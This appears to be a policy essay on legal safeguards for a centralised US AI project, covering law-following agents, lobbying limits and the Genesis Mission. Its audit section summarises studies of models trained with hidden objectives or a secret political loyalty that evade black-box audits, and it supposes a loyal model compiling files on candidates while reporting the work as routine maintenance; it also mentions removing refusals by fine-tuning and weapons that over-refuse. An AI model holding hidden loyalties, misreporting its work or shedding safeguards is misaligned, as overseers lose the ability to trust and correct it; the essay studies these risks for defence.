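**Unclear law.** An agent cannot reliably refuse illegal orders if lawyers disagree about what is illegal. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that current models can already reason about ordinary legal texts, that an agent could consult lawyers in hard cases, and that it need not follow every law. They care most that it follows the core parts of constitutional and criminal law. They leave open how an agent should judge whether an action is likely to be illegal. One method discussed in Cambridge is to predict what a court would decide. The project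 would then have to choose how likely illegality must be before the agent refuses. With a threshold of 50%, the agent would carry out an order that had a 45% chance of being illegal, so the threshold for sensitive tasks should be much lower.

**Rulers who change the law.** A legislature could legalise persecution, and a law-following agent might then help with it. The Constitution would still forbid some such laws, and passing a law requires public votes, which give opponents time to organise. Reinterpreting a law is quicker than passing one. In February 2025 President Trump ordered executive branch employees to treat his and the Attorney General's opinions on the law as controlling. If the project trained its agents to do the same, the White House could change what they refused without asking Congress. The agents should follow the courts where the courts and the President disagree, and the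 rules of use should forbid some things that the law allows.

An AI system might wrongly refuse a lawful order in an emergency. The workshop proceedings give the example of an autonomous weapon that refuses to fire on a lawful target and endangers the soldiers relying on it. Testers can look for excessive caution as well as obedience to illegal orders, and people can keep the ability to do urgent tasks themselves. The project could also have an emergency override that needs several approvals, expires within hours and notifies Congress automatically. But someone trying to seize power would have a strong incentive to declare an emergency, so the override should never permit action against elections, courts or the legislature.

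Good rules would not guarantee that the agents followed them. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) treats technical feasibility as separate from the proposal's legal foundations. O'Keefe and colleagues themselves acknowledge that nobody knows how to make AI reliably obey a given set of constraints. An agent with a hidden loyalty could also pass tests that did not trigger it.

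### Auditing models for secret loyalties

Researchers study this problem by planting a hidden objective in a model and seeing whether others can find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to seek high scores from the system that graded its answers, even by exploiting the grader's errors, and to conceal that it was doing so. Three of four teams found the objective. They had access to the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send it prompts.

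In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) fine-tuned three sizes of Qwen-2.5, an open model, to favour one politician. The models encouraged users who expressed extreme views to act on them when this would help the politician, and otherwise behaved like ordinary assistants. The loyalty appeared in about 70% of the conversations meant to trigger it, at most 2.5% of similar conversations without the trigger, and at most 1% of conversations about a different politician.

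They then tried to expose the loyalty with five prompting techniques, such as asking about it directly or writing the start of the model's answer for it. They tried each technique 30 times on each model.

| What the auditor knew | Attempts that exposed the loyalty |
|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| What triggers this loyalty | 0% |
| Whom the model serves | 0% to 17% |
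| Whom the model serves, when harmless data made up most of the training set | 0% to 3% |

The low figures in the last two rows are slightly less discouraging than they look, because they count single attempts. An auditor who had the right name and asked many times might well see a sign. But Lamerton and Roger knew what they had planted and checked each apparent success by hand, which a real auditor could not do with the same confidence.

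The project's auditors could at least start with the people who had most to gain, such as the President, the director and senior engineers. Testing 50 names against 40 possible triggers, with 20 conversations for each combination, would take 40,000 conversations. Lamerton and Roger consider an exhaustive search too expensive, but a national project could easily afford this smaller one. The more serious problem is that the real trigger might not be among the 40.

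Auditors also need a model without a planted loyalty for comparison. When an automated auditor knew both the name and the trigger, the smallest disloyal model gave loyal-looking answers in 40% of its conversations, compared with 70% for the original version, which had no planted loyalty. The auditor's leading questions evidently produced much of the behaviour. If every recent model came from the same project, auditors might have no trustworthy model for comparison.

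Checking the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger had another AI model rate 100 random conversations from each training set by how worrying they seemed. When 12.5% of the training data was planted, five of the seven conversations with the highest rating were planted. When about 3% was planted, one of the three conversations with the highest rating was. These counts are tiny, but finding a single planted conversation could be enough to start an investigation.

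An expert might write training data that looks harmless, and an insider could remove the suspicious files before an audit. The project could guard against removal by giving an outside body a digital fingerprint of each file before training, so that auditors could later confirm they had received the same data. Auditors should also examine the models' internal workings. Lamerton and Roger did not test this approach but think it may be more revealing. Their largest model was far smaller than a frontier model, and they expect a well-funded attacker to build a more reliable loyalty than they did. For now, a clean audit would be only weak evidence that a model has no such loyalty.

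### A request for files on political opponents

Suppose a senior White House official wants the project's AI to compile files on 40 opposition candidates, using tax returns, travel records and private messages that federal agencies hold.

The official has no account on the system, so he asks the director. Under a law like the tax law of 1998, making that request is a crime, and the director has to report him. If the director is his ally and tells an engineer to enter the request, the engineer has the same duty. The engineer is then the only person left in the position Walters was in, whereas the tax service might have needed dozens of people to carry out such a request.

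The published rules of use forbid partisan work, so the official calls the task a security review. The Privacy Act of 1974 generally stops agencies from keeping records of how people use their rights to free speech and assembly, but makes an exception for authorised law enforcement. A law-following agent would ask which investigation the files belong to and refuse if there was none. If the Attorney General then opened an investigation, the agent might no longer be confident the order was illegal. The rules of use should therefore require a judge's approval for any file on a candidate, whatever the stated purpose.

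If several companies were competing, the official could take the request to another supplier after the first refused. A single project has the advantage that its refusal would leave him with no other frontier model in the country. But if he got the refusal removed, no rival company would have a comparable system to uncover what he had done.

The director might be able to remove a model's usual refusals quickly. Developers often keep versions without them for safety testing, and anyone who can fine-tune the model can make another such version. The rules of use would have to cover every version, and any training that weakens refusals should count as a sensitive task that needs several approvals.

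If the model were secretly loyal to the official, it might compile the files and describe the work as routine maintenance. The separate records would still show which databases it had opened, and GAO would have a copy. Senior members of Congress from both parties could then see that the project had searched for 40 candidates, all from one party.

If the official also had allies among the engineers who run the recording software, the remaining protection would have to come from outside the project. The tax service and other agencies hold the information he wants, and Congress could forbid them to release it to the project without a judge's order. The agencies' own staff, or AI systems that the project does not operate, should control the databases. If the project's AI agents also ran the tax service's computers, the official could open the files without anyone else's permission.

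## Legal limits on lobbying, publicity and investment: Fannie Mae, the TVA and the Postal Service

A project that obeyed every rule on who may command its AI could still use that AI to win support for itself. Its director might want a bigger budget, a weaker board or permission to sell to the public, and Congress would have to approve most of these changes. Hadshar and Davidson's Forethought note suggests restricting the project's rights to earn money, buy advertising, invest in media companies and lobby politicians, but does not draft the restrictions.

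American law already restricts some of these activities for ordinary agencies. Congress has also limited the business activities of the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a public electricity producer, and the Postal Service. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two mortgage companies with public charters, had no comparable limit on lobbying until 2008.

### Why an AI project might need stricter limits

Ordinary agencies campaign for themselves too. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight of Agency Public Communications* explains that agencies often want more independence from Congress and can gain it by building up supporters, who may then pressure legislators. An agency has to do this with press officers and a modest budget, but an AI project might have systems that argue better than any press officer, and enough revenue to use them without asking Congress for money.

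The best evidence on persuasion is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026, later revised), a preprint reporting four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it for about 14 minutes with an AI system or a person, without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

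The human persuaders had good reasons to try hard. Most groups competed for prizes of up to £1,000, and the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition.

| Persuaders | Preparation | Average shift compared with the control group, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | None | 4.7 |
| Professional fundraisers | Saw the issues a week ahead | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | About 3 hours of practice | 7.2 |
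| Elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research, and a say in choosing the issues | 8.3 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | About 8 more hours, with a tool that showed what the AI would have said | 9.7 |
| AI | Instructions to persuade with information | About 13 to 14 |

The AI lost its advantage over the coached debaters only when the researchers limited it to about 50 words per message and delayed its replies by about a minute and a half, to match a person. Without those limits, it averaged 294 words per message, answered in under a second, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 12 under the limits. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants mostly could not tell when a persuader was making things up.

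In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Fundraisers from a firm that had collected for the charity for seven years raised the average gift by 6.6 pence, and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants again in September 2026, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and its effect on donations was no longer detectable. The participants were also paid volunteers, and most people would not spend 15 minutes arguing with a stranger about policy. So the experiments don't show that AI could decide an election. But a project that wanted to defeat a bill might need to change opinions only for the week of the vote, and it could talk to the same people again before the next vote. Nobody has yet tested whether repeated conversations make the effect last.

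Hackenburg and colleagues add that persuasive AI could give power to its suppliers as well as its users, because a developer can decide which positions a model will argue for. Even if a centralised project never spoke to the public, it could train its models to describe the project slightly more favourably than its critics, and this bias could spread through the companies' products in the same way a secret loyalty could.

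Large profits would weaken Congress's control over the project's budget. The project could also use the money to buy a television network or shares in the companies it was supposed to treat equally.

### What federal law restricts

Three sets of rules would matter most: the Anti-Lobbying Act of 1919, the appropriations riders that ban publicity and propaganda, and the Government Corporation Control Act of 1945, which deals with the finances of publicly owned companies.

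| Rule | What it restricts | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-Lobbying Act | Spending appropriated money to influence legislators or officials on laws, policies or budgets | Requests to Congress through official channels, and communications the Attorney General exempts to protect national security |
| Lobbying rider | Agency material designed to support or defeat a bill before Congress | Advocacy that does not ask people to contact Congress |
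| Propaganda rider | Messages that hide the agency's authorship, praise the agency itself or serve a purely partisan purpose | Open advocacy, even if it is one-sided |
| Government Corporation Control Act | Budgets, audits, borrowing and the creation of subsidiaries | Lobbying and advertising |

The Congressional Research Service's *Lobbying Congress with Appropriated Funds* (2015) shows that the Justice Department reads the Anti-Lobbying Act narrowly. The Act's text, as Congress amended it in 2002, covers letters, calls, advertisements and any "other device" meant to influence a legislator. Under the department's reading, however, officials may promote the administration's policies in public and lobby members of Congress directly, partly because the Constitution tells the President to recommend laws. The department would act only against a large "grass-roots" campaign that used private messages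 to ask people expressly to contact Congress, and in 1989 it suggested ignoring campaigns that cost less than $50,000.

GAO, which interprets the riders, also looks for a clear appeal to contact Congress. In 1980 it considered airbag displays that the Transportation Department had put up while Congress was debating whether to require airbags. GAO thought the displays were an obvious lobbying ploy but lawful, because they did not urge anyone to write to a representative.

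An AI system could easily stay within that rule. The systems in the 2026 experiments changed people's opinions just by arguing, and a project could leave people who now opposed a bill to complain about it on their own. The $50,000 threshold would not help much either. If a conversation cost 10 cents, $50,000 would pay for 500,000 of them.

The national security exception would be even more useful to an AI project. The Attorney General could decide that defeating a bill to pause training was necessary to stay ahead of China, and the Anti-Lobbying Act would then let the project spend public money to defeat it.

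The Government Corporation Control Act requires wholly owned corporations to submit yearly budgets through the President and undergo audits. The Treasury has some control over their borrowing, and an agency needs legal authority to create or acquire a corporation to do its work. The act applies only to corporations that Congress has listed, so the founding statute would have to add the project to the list. A corporation that funds itself through sales might argue that the lobbying bans do not apply because its money was never appropriated. Congress largely ruled out that argument for the Postal Service by appropriating all the Service's revenue to it in statute. The project's charter would need a similar provision.

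The rules are weakly enforced. By 2015, nearly a century after the Anti-Lobbying Act became law, the government had apparently never indicted anyone under it. Until 2002, an offender could face a fine, a year in prison and dismissal. The penalty is now a civil one of $10,000 to $100,000 per forbidden expenditure, before adjustment for inflation. Oleszek's *Executive Lobbying* notes that Congress has to rely on the Justice Department for any prosecution. In 2005, the department told agencies that GAO's opinions on covert propaganda did not bind them.

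### The EPA's clean water campaign

A 2015 ruling by the Government Accountability Office (GAO) shows what enforcement usually involves. In 2014, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed a rule on which streams and wetlands federal law protects from pollution, and opponents in Congress introduced bills to block it. The EPA promoted its proposal on social media. Senator James Inhofe, who chaired the committee that oversees the EPA, asked GAO whether the promotion was legal.

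The EPA had used Thunderclap, a website that posted one message on many people's accounts at once. The agency wrote the message, which included the words "I support EPA's efforts to protect it", and asked people to let Thunderclap post it from their accounts. It needed 500 volunteers and got 980. Thunderclap posted the message at 2 p.m. on 29 September 2014 and estimated that it could have reached 1.8 million people.

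The EPA argued it had hidden nothing, since its name was on the sign-up page and the message linked to its website. GAO's *Environmental Protection Agency--Application of Publicity or Propaganda and Anti-Lobbying Provisions* (2015) rejected this argument. The volunteers knew who had written the message, but their friends, the real audience, saw what looked like a personal opinion. GAO called the message covert propaganda. It had reached the same conclusion in 2004 about the Medicare agency's ready-made news videos, which television stations could broadcast as if their own reporters had made them.

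GAO allowed other parts of the campaign. The EPA had written tweets correcting supposed myths about the proposal for people to share, and these were lawful because each ended with the agency's Twitter name. Posts praising the new rule were also lawful because they promoted a policy more than the agency itself.

The other breach arose from an April 2015 blog post in which an EPA official explained why he cared about clean water. He linked to pages by two environmental groups, both of which had buttons for sending messages to Congress. The EPA said it could not be responsible for other people's websites. GAO answered that the agency had chosen the links while bills to stop the rule were pending, and had therefore joined in the groups' appeal to contact Congress.

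Because Congress had forbidden the spending, the EPA had also broken the Antideficiency Act, which bars agencies from spending money without authority. GAO told the agency to calculate the cost and report the breach to the President and Congress. Nobody had to repay the money or correct the message. The EPA had issued its final rule more than six months before GAO's ruling.

Some rulings take much longer. GAO's *Department of Homeland Security—Application of an Appropriations Act Prohibition* (May 2026) found that the department had broken a spending ban by creating its Disinformation Governance Board, which it had dissolved in 2022. An administration can also ignore GAO's rulings. Government Executive (2025) reported that the White House had repeatedly dismissed findings that it was unlawfully withholding money.

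Partisan messages are especially hard to stop. Common Cause (2025) asked GAO in October to investigate a banner on the housing department's website that blamed a government shutdown on "the Radical Left in Congress". Under GAO's usual test, a partisan message is unlawful only if it has no connection at all with the agency's official work. The banner also promised that the department would use its resources to help people in need, so the department could at least argue that the message was connected with its work.

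The EPA's opponents could see its campaign because the agency ran it in public. If an AI system persuaded people in separate private conversations, a senator might have no evidence of a campaign unless inspectors could read what the system had written.

### How Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac protected themselves

Congress created Fannie Mae in 1938 to buy mortgages from lenders, who could then use the money to make more loans. It sold the company to private shareholders in 1968 and created a competitor, Freddie Mac, in 1970. Their charters barred both from lending directly to home buyers. In return they paid no state or local income tax. They could also borrow cheaply because investors assumed the government would rescue them.

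The Congressional Budget Office estimated that these privileges were worth $6.5 billion in 1995, and that the companies kept about $2.1 billion of that for their shareholders and managers. They spent a small part of such gains protecting the arrangement. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which investigated the crash of 2008, the two companies reported spending more than $164 million on lobbying from 1999 to 2008. Their employees and political committees gave another $15 million to federal election campaigns. The lobbying averaged about $16 million a year, less than 1% of what the companies had kept in 1995.

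Much of the effort went into keeping their regulator weak. The companies funded the regulator through a levy, but Congress had to approve its budget every year. When the regulator began examining Fannie Mae's accounts, the company's managers told their lobbyists to get the regulator itself investigated. They also wanted Congress to cut the regulator's budget until its director left, according to its 2006 report.

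In 2005 a Senate committee approved a bill that would have strengthened the regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac and reduced the two companies' mortgage holdings. Freddie Mac secretly paid a consulting firm $2 million to stir up opposition in the home states of 17 Republican senators, as the Associated Press revealed in 2008, and the full Senate never voted on the bill. In 2006 Freddie Mac paid $3.8 million, then a record, to settle a complaint about 85 fundraising events it had organised for politicians.

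Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac competed for mortgages, but this did not restrain their lobbying, because both benefited from the same privileges. In 1999, several large banks and lenders that would have gained if the two companies were weaker formed a group to lobby against them. Even these wealthy opponents did not get a strong regulator until the housing market was collapsing.

In July 2008 Congress created the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA). In September the FHFA took control of both companies, which were close to failure. The agency's director, James Lockhart, announced on 7 September that all the companies' political activities, including lobbying, would stop immediately. The Treasury eventually put about $191 billion into the companies.

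Lockhart's order worked at once because the FHFA had taken over the powers of the companies' directors and shareholders, so the agency did not have to prove a breach or sue anyone. But the order came after lobbying had helped the companies avoid closer supervision for years. It also depends on the FHFA's director, who decides whether the companies may lobby. In March 2025 a new director, William Pulte, made himself chairman of both companies' boards.

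Public ownership would make it easier to ban the project from lobbying. Private companies have a constitutional right to petition the government, so Congress would have had trouble banning a financially healthy Fannie Mae from lobbying. A government-owned body probably has no such right against Congress, so a ban could apply from the day the project opened. Congress would lose this advantage if it chose a privately owned company like Comsat instead.

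In 2008 Congress also fixed the weakness in the regulator's funding by letting the FHFA set its levy without an annual vote. This makes it harder for the companies' allies in Congress to punish the agency. An AI project's inspectors could be funded the same way, while the project itself would still have to ask Congress for money.

### The TVA's fence and debt ceiling

Congress set up the TVA in 1933 to build dams and bring electricity to a poor region around Tennessee. Neighbouring private companies complained about competing with a federal body that paid no federal income tax. By the 1950s the TVA needed new power stations, and the Eisenhower administration did not want to pay for them.

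The compromise of 1959 allowed the TVA to sell bonds, but its debt could not exceed $750 million. The TVA also could not become a source of power outside the area it had supplied on 1 July 1957, apart from a narrow margin for growth. People in the industry call this territorial limit "the fence".

The fence has lasted for more than 65 years, and neighbouring power companies have had a reason to watch for breaches. In the 1960s a private company, Kentucky Utilities, sued to stop a distributor of TVA power from taking its customers in two small Tennessee towns. In 1968 the Supreme Court decided that the company had a right to sue, because Congress had adopted the fence partly to protect companies like it. The company still lost, because the justices accepted the TVA's view that the towns were inside the TVA's area. A competitor can therefore sue to enforce such a limit, but may lose if the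 limit is vague.

The fence also protects the TVA from competition. A 1992 law largely stops other producers from using the TVA's lines to reach customers inside the fence, so most people there cannot choose another supplier. A similar bargain over AI might confine the project to pre-training and, in return, permanently ban private pre-training. The companies that fine-tuned the project's models might support this if it kept new competitors out, and their customers would pay for it.

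The debt ceiling was less effective at first. By 1979 Congress had raised it four times, to $30 billion, 40 times the original limit. During those years the TVA planned 17 nuclear reactors, far more than the region turned out to need, and it abandoned many of them. By 1994 it owed about $26 billion. If Congress raises a ceiling whenever the borrower approaches it, the ceiling mostly just requires the borrower to justify taking on more debt.

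Congress has not raised the TVA's borrowing ceiling since 1979, and by 2025 inflation had reduced its real value by more than three-quarters. This puts pressure on the TVA to charge its customers now for power stations that will last for decades. It has also encouraged the TVA to borrow in other ways. In 2003 the city utility in Memphis paid the TVA $1.5 billion in advance for 15 years of electricity. This worked much like a loan, but the TVA did not count it towards the ceiling.

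An AI project could do the same by selling companies advance rights to models it had not yet built. Those companies would lose money if a regulator paused the project, so they would have a reason to lobby for the project. A ceiling on the project's debt should count prepayments and long leases, and Congress should have to review the ceiling every few years so that inflation does not lower its real value without a decision by Congress.

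### The Postal Service's ban on new businesses

In the 1990s email began to threaten the postage revenue that funds most of the Postal Service's work. The Postal Service tried selling prepaid phone cards and other new products, and later offered electronic bill payment. GAO found that 19 new products together lost about $85 million between 1995 and 1997. Private companies also objected that the Postal Service, which has a legal monopoly on letters, could use stamp revenue to cover its losses in their markets.

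The Postal Accountability and Enhancement Act of 2006 ended most of these experiments. It defined postal services as the delivery of letters, printed matter and packages, and closely related work. It barred the Postal Service from starting any other kind of service. For the other services the Postal Service already offered, a commission had to decide whether the public needed them and whether private companies could meet that need.

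Mail volume then fell from about 213 billion items in 2006 to about 112 billion in 2024, and the Postal Service could not freely seek other income. In 2014 its inspector general estimated that simple financial services, such as small loans, might bring in $8.9 billion a year. That estimate was optimistic because it assumed that the Service could win a tenth of everything that poorly served households spent on fees and interest. Another part of the same act also caused much of the Service's losses after 2006 by requiring it to pay in advance for the health care of future retirees.

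In 2021 the Postal Service tested such a limit with a small trial. It could not have introduced cheque cashing as a new service, but it already sold gift cards, so it offered something close: customers in four cities could exchange a pay cheque of up to $500 for a gift card, and six people did. In 2022 Congress loosened the ban slightly by allowing the Service to work for state and local governments.

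For an AI project, the commission's test is more useful than the fixed definition. Congress could not list every use of AI that the project should avoid, because many do not exist yet. Instead, it could forbid any new activity until a regulator had published a finding that the country needed the activity and no private company could provide it. The charter could also let anyone with an interest complain to the regulator about a breach and then go to a federal appeals court, as they can with the postal commission.

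Competition law should also apply explicitly to the project. In 2004 the Supreme Court held that nobody could sue the Postal Service under the antitrust laws because it was part of the government. The 2006 act changed this for services the Postal Service sells in competition with private companies. Without an explicit provision, an AI project could favour one company over another in ways that would be illegal for a private monopoly.

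### Clauses for the project's charter

A ban needs someone to enforce it when the Justice Department will not. Federal courts hear suits only from people who have suffered a definite injury, so a citizen cannot sue just because the government is breaking the law. For each clause, the table lists people whom the charter could put in a position to sue.

| Subject | Draft clause | Who could sue |
|---|---|---|
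| Lobbying | The project may answer questions from Congress and send it written requests approved by the board. It may not otherwise try to influence legislation or elections, or pay others to do so, with money from any source. It must publish all its contacts with legislators within 30 days, leaving out only military and technical secrets. | Anyone to whom the project refuses the published record |
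| Advertising | The project may advertise jobs, contracts and safety warnings under its own name. It may not run other publicity campaigns, or train or instruct any AI system to favour the project, an official or a party. | People who receive an unlawful message, for a fixed sum each; companies that bought a biased model |
| Media ownership | The project may not own, fund or lend to any news organisation, publisher, broadcaster or social network. | Competing media companies |
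| Shareholdings | The project may not hold shares or any other claim on a company's profits. It must keep spare cash in Treasury securities. | Competitors of the company concerned |
| Retained profits | The project may keep a reserve of six months' running costs. It must return anything above that to the companies that buy its models, in proportion to what they paid. | Those companies, or an association acting for them |
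| Staff leaving for industry | For two years after leaving, senior staff may not work for, advise or own shares in a company that buys the project's models. The project pays them most of their salary during that time. | The project, and competitors of the company that hired them |

Limits on lobbying are the hardest of these to enforce in court, because an agency that misleads the public about a bill harms no one in particular. A 2005 Senate bill would have let private citizens sue officials who authorised propaganda, but it did not pass, and courts might have dismissed many of the suits. The project's duty to publish a record of its contacts avoids part of this problem. In 1998 the Supreme Court let a group of voters sue for information that a statute entitled them to see. A journalist could therefore sue for the record, even if only the Justice Department could punish any violations it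 revealed.

Members of Congress can also sometimes sue if a law gives them a personal right. For example, an appropriations rider protects their right to visit immigration detention centres without notice. After a judge blocked a rule requiring a week's notice, Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem reissued it in January 2026 and said she was using money that the rider did not cover. Roll Call's *Judge again blocks DHS policy on lawmaker detention center visits* (2026) reports that 13 House members who had sued won an order blocking the new version until the case ends. The charter could give senior members of both parties a personal right to see the project's records. The lobbying clause includes the words "with money from any source" to rule out arguments like Noem's.

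The clause leaves out the Attorney General's national security exception because the project could claim it for almost anything. The clause would stop the project's staff and AI systems from running the President's campaign for a bill, but the President could still make speeches in favour of the project, which Congress probably could not forbid.

One drawback of silencing the project in this way is that the companies that bought its models could still lobby, including for lower prices or weaker safety tests, and the project could not advertise a reply. Its board should still be able to publish factual reports and answer Congress in public. A company might also lobby on the project's behalf without being asked, in the hope of better treatment. The project would have less to offer in return because it would have to supply every company on the same terms and on the same day.

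The advertising clause covers training because a biased model could influence people more than any poster. A breach through training would be hard to prove, for the same reasons that secret loyalties are hard to find. Fixed damages would help with ordinary messages. The law on unwanted calls and texts already gives recipients $500 for each one, but the government itself is immune, as the Supreme Court noted in a 2016 case about recruiting texts that a contractor had sent for the Navy. The charter would have to waive that immunity for the project. Even then, the state secrets doctrine might end a lawsuit that depended on how the project had trained a model.

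Media companies and other businesses would find their clauses easier to use, because they know their markets, an investment is hard to hide for long, and they could show a loss, as Kentucky Utilities did. A total ban on owning shares would stop the project from taking a stake in a struggling chip maker it needed, but if the country has to rescue such a company, the Treasury can do it under a separate law.

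Returning surplus profits to the buyers instead of the Treasury gives the buyers a sum of money to sue for and means the government earns nothing from higher prices. Buyers might hesitate to sue their only supplier, so an association should be able to act for them. A project funded entirely by appropriations would have no profits to return, so the clause would matter only if Congress later let it charge. The limit on reserves would slow construction, because the project would have to ask Congress or investors for money before it built each large data centre.

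The clause on departing staff addresses favours that no lobbying record would show. An engineer who hopes to join one of the licensed companies has a reason to help it beforehand, for example with advice on how the next model will work. Existing federal law mostly restricts former officials from contacting their old agency and leaves them free to take most jobs. At Fannie Mae, Franklin Raines moved in both directions, leaving his post as vice chairman to become President Clinton's budget director and later returning as chief executive. Two years of paid waiting would be expensive, and some researchers would refuse to join because that long away from frontier AI could make their knowledge obsolete. Congress could limit the clause to people who choose which companies get access, set prices or have direct access to the weights.

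## What the United States did in 2025 and 2026: the Genesis Mission, compulsion, shares and a voluntary accord

Congress has written no such charter, because there is no centralised project to govern. The federal government gained influence over AI in 2025 and 2026, but mostly through decisions by President Trump and his officials, which they or their successors can reverse just as quickly.

### The Genesis Mission

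Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order on 24 November 2025. The White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025) compares the mission's urgency to that of the Manhattan Project, but the mission's purpose is much narrower. Genesis is meant to train scientific models on the government's scientific data, the largest such collection in the world, and to build AI agents that test hypotheses and automate parts of research.

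The Energy Department, which owns 17 national laboratories, runs the programme. Darío Gil, the department's under secretary for science, directs it. The President's science adviser provides general leadership and coordinates the other agencies.

Researchers are to work on a shared system called the American Science and Security Platform. It combines the laboratories' supercomputers with secure cloud computing, federal data, models for particular sciences and tools for running robotic laboratories. The order gave the department 270 days, until 21 August 2026, to try to show the platform working on at least one problem.

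The partner companies include Microsoft, Google, AMD, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Energy Official Believes Genesis Mission Will Unlock Rapid Scientific Discovery* (2026). A consortium matches companies and universities with the laboratories and helps them complete agreements. ExecutiveGov's *DOE Unveils Genesis Mission Consortium* reports that the consortium's members also run working groups on subjects such as building and validating models.

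Under the order, the Energy Department must vet everyone who uses the platform and hold outside partners to uniform rules on secrecy, privacy and export controls. The order left ownership, licensing and trade secrets to policies the department would write. According to MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS*, research teams usually keep their inventions and the government gets a right to use them. American universities have worked on similar terms since 1980. Those terms suit patents better than AI models, because a right to use an invention does not determine who may hold a model's weights or fine-tune it.

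The Energy Secretary must report on Genesis every year to the President, through the science adviser and the budget office. The report covers the platform's capabilities, its users, research results, partnerships and any new powers the department wants. The order does not require the Secretary to report accidents or dangerous capabilities, or to send the report to Congress. It creates no rights enforceable in court, and any President could revoke it.

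### Its budget, and its distance from a centralised project

By July 2026, federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion to Genesis. FedScoop's *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission* (2026) counted 20 agencies. In late November, FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* reported the same total but around 15 agencies. Companies had promised another $2.5 billion in computing, access to models and similar contributions, so the value depends partly on the prices the companies put on them.

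Gil told MeriTalk's audience that Genesis had received more than 5,000 proposals and started 297 projects. The largest grants so far are modest by the standards of frontier AI. ExecutiveGov's *DOE Awards $159M to 12 Genesis Mission Phase II Projects* reports that the Energy Department gave 12 projects a total of $159 million for work on subjects such as fusion, enzymes and particle accelerators. Gil said in November that a shortage of money was limiting the programme. He also said that preparing scientific data for AI still required a huge effort.

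The White House asked for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office in the 2027 budget year, but both chambers of Congress rejected the request. The Senate's draft bill would allow about $468 million for Genesis work across three of the department's offices. Congress had not passed either chamber's version by late November, and the temporary funding law expires on 11 December.

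The Defense Department, by contrast, expected to commit more than $1.3 billion to Genesis in the same year. If Congress provides both sums, it will contribute almost three times as much as the Energy Department, which runs the programme. Some of the work is already military, including a challenge to speed up the design of weapons components. The agency that contributes the most money to a shared programme tends to control it, so the Energy Department's formal leadership may come to matter less.

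Still, Genesis is far from a centralised project. At its peak in the 1960s, NASA spent about 0.7% of American output, which would be more than $200 billion a year today. The agencies' and companies' commitments to Genesis total less than 4% of that, even if they delivered everything in a single year. Genesis also leaves every company free to train frontier models, and it depends on some of those companies for its own models.

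The Genesis Mission could still make centralising easier. Jamison (2026) notes in *The Genesis Mission* that the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the country's nuclear weapons, will concentrate on classified AI development. A President who wanted to go further would already have cleared staff, secure computers and agreements with leading AI developers. No founding statute would limit him, because Congress's only part in the programme has been to fund it.

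### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Genesis attracts companies with data and contracts. In early 2026 the administration also tried to force a company to accept its terms.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), they later received a special version, Claude Gov, under looser conditions than those for ordinary customers. By January 2026 the conditions permitted offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but still prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans.

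In autumn 2025 the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, asked Anthropic to drop every restriction on the use of its model, Claude, and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous weapons and on surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run lethal weapons by itself. Anthropic also objected that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. A legal limit on what an agency may collect protects people less once a model can read and combine everything the agency may lawfully hold.

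Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on the 27th. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would declare it a supply-chain risk, a label Congress had created to keep sabotaged technology out of military systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make the company supply Claude without the restrictions. The court later pointed out that Hegseth had threatened to treat Anthropic both as a danger to national security and as essential to it.

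Amodei refused. On 27 February Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Anthropic received the formal designation on 4 March. That morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the memo justifying the designation, emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to an agreement.

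Civilian agencies obeyed the President's order within days. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused a request to use Claude, and the National Nuclear Security Administration told its teams to pause work that used Anthropic's models. The dispute was over two clauses in a military contract, but a single social media post extended it to agencies that had never objected to either clause.

### What the Defense Production Act allows

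Hegseth chose the designation, so no court had to decide whether he could have used the Defense Production Act this way. Congress passed the Act in 1950, during the Korean War, and has to renew most of it every few years.

Its main power lets the President give defence orders priority. A company that receives such an order must normally accept it and fill it before its other work. The President can also allocate materials, services and facilities. Before using this power to control the general civilian market for a material, he must find that the material is scarce and essential to national defence. Other provisions let the government lend money, promise to buy products, demand information from companies, and sponsor agreements between competitors that might otherwise break antitrust law.

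The dispute is over whether a priority order can change what a company sells as well as who gets it first. Federal rules let a supplier reject an order if the buyer won't meet the supplier's regular terms of sale, or if the order is for something the supplier doesn't supply. Anthropic could argue that its ban on the two uses is one of its regular terms, and that it has never sold an unrestricted Claude.

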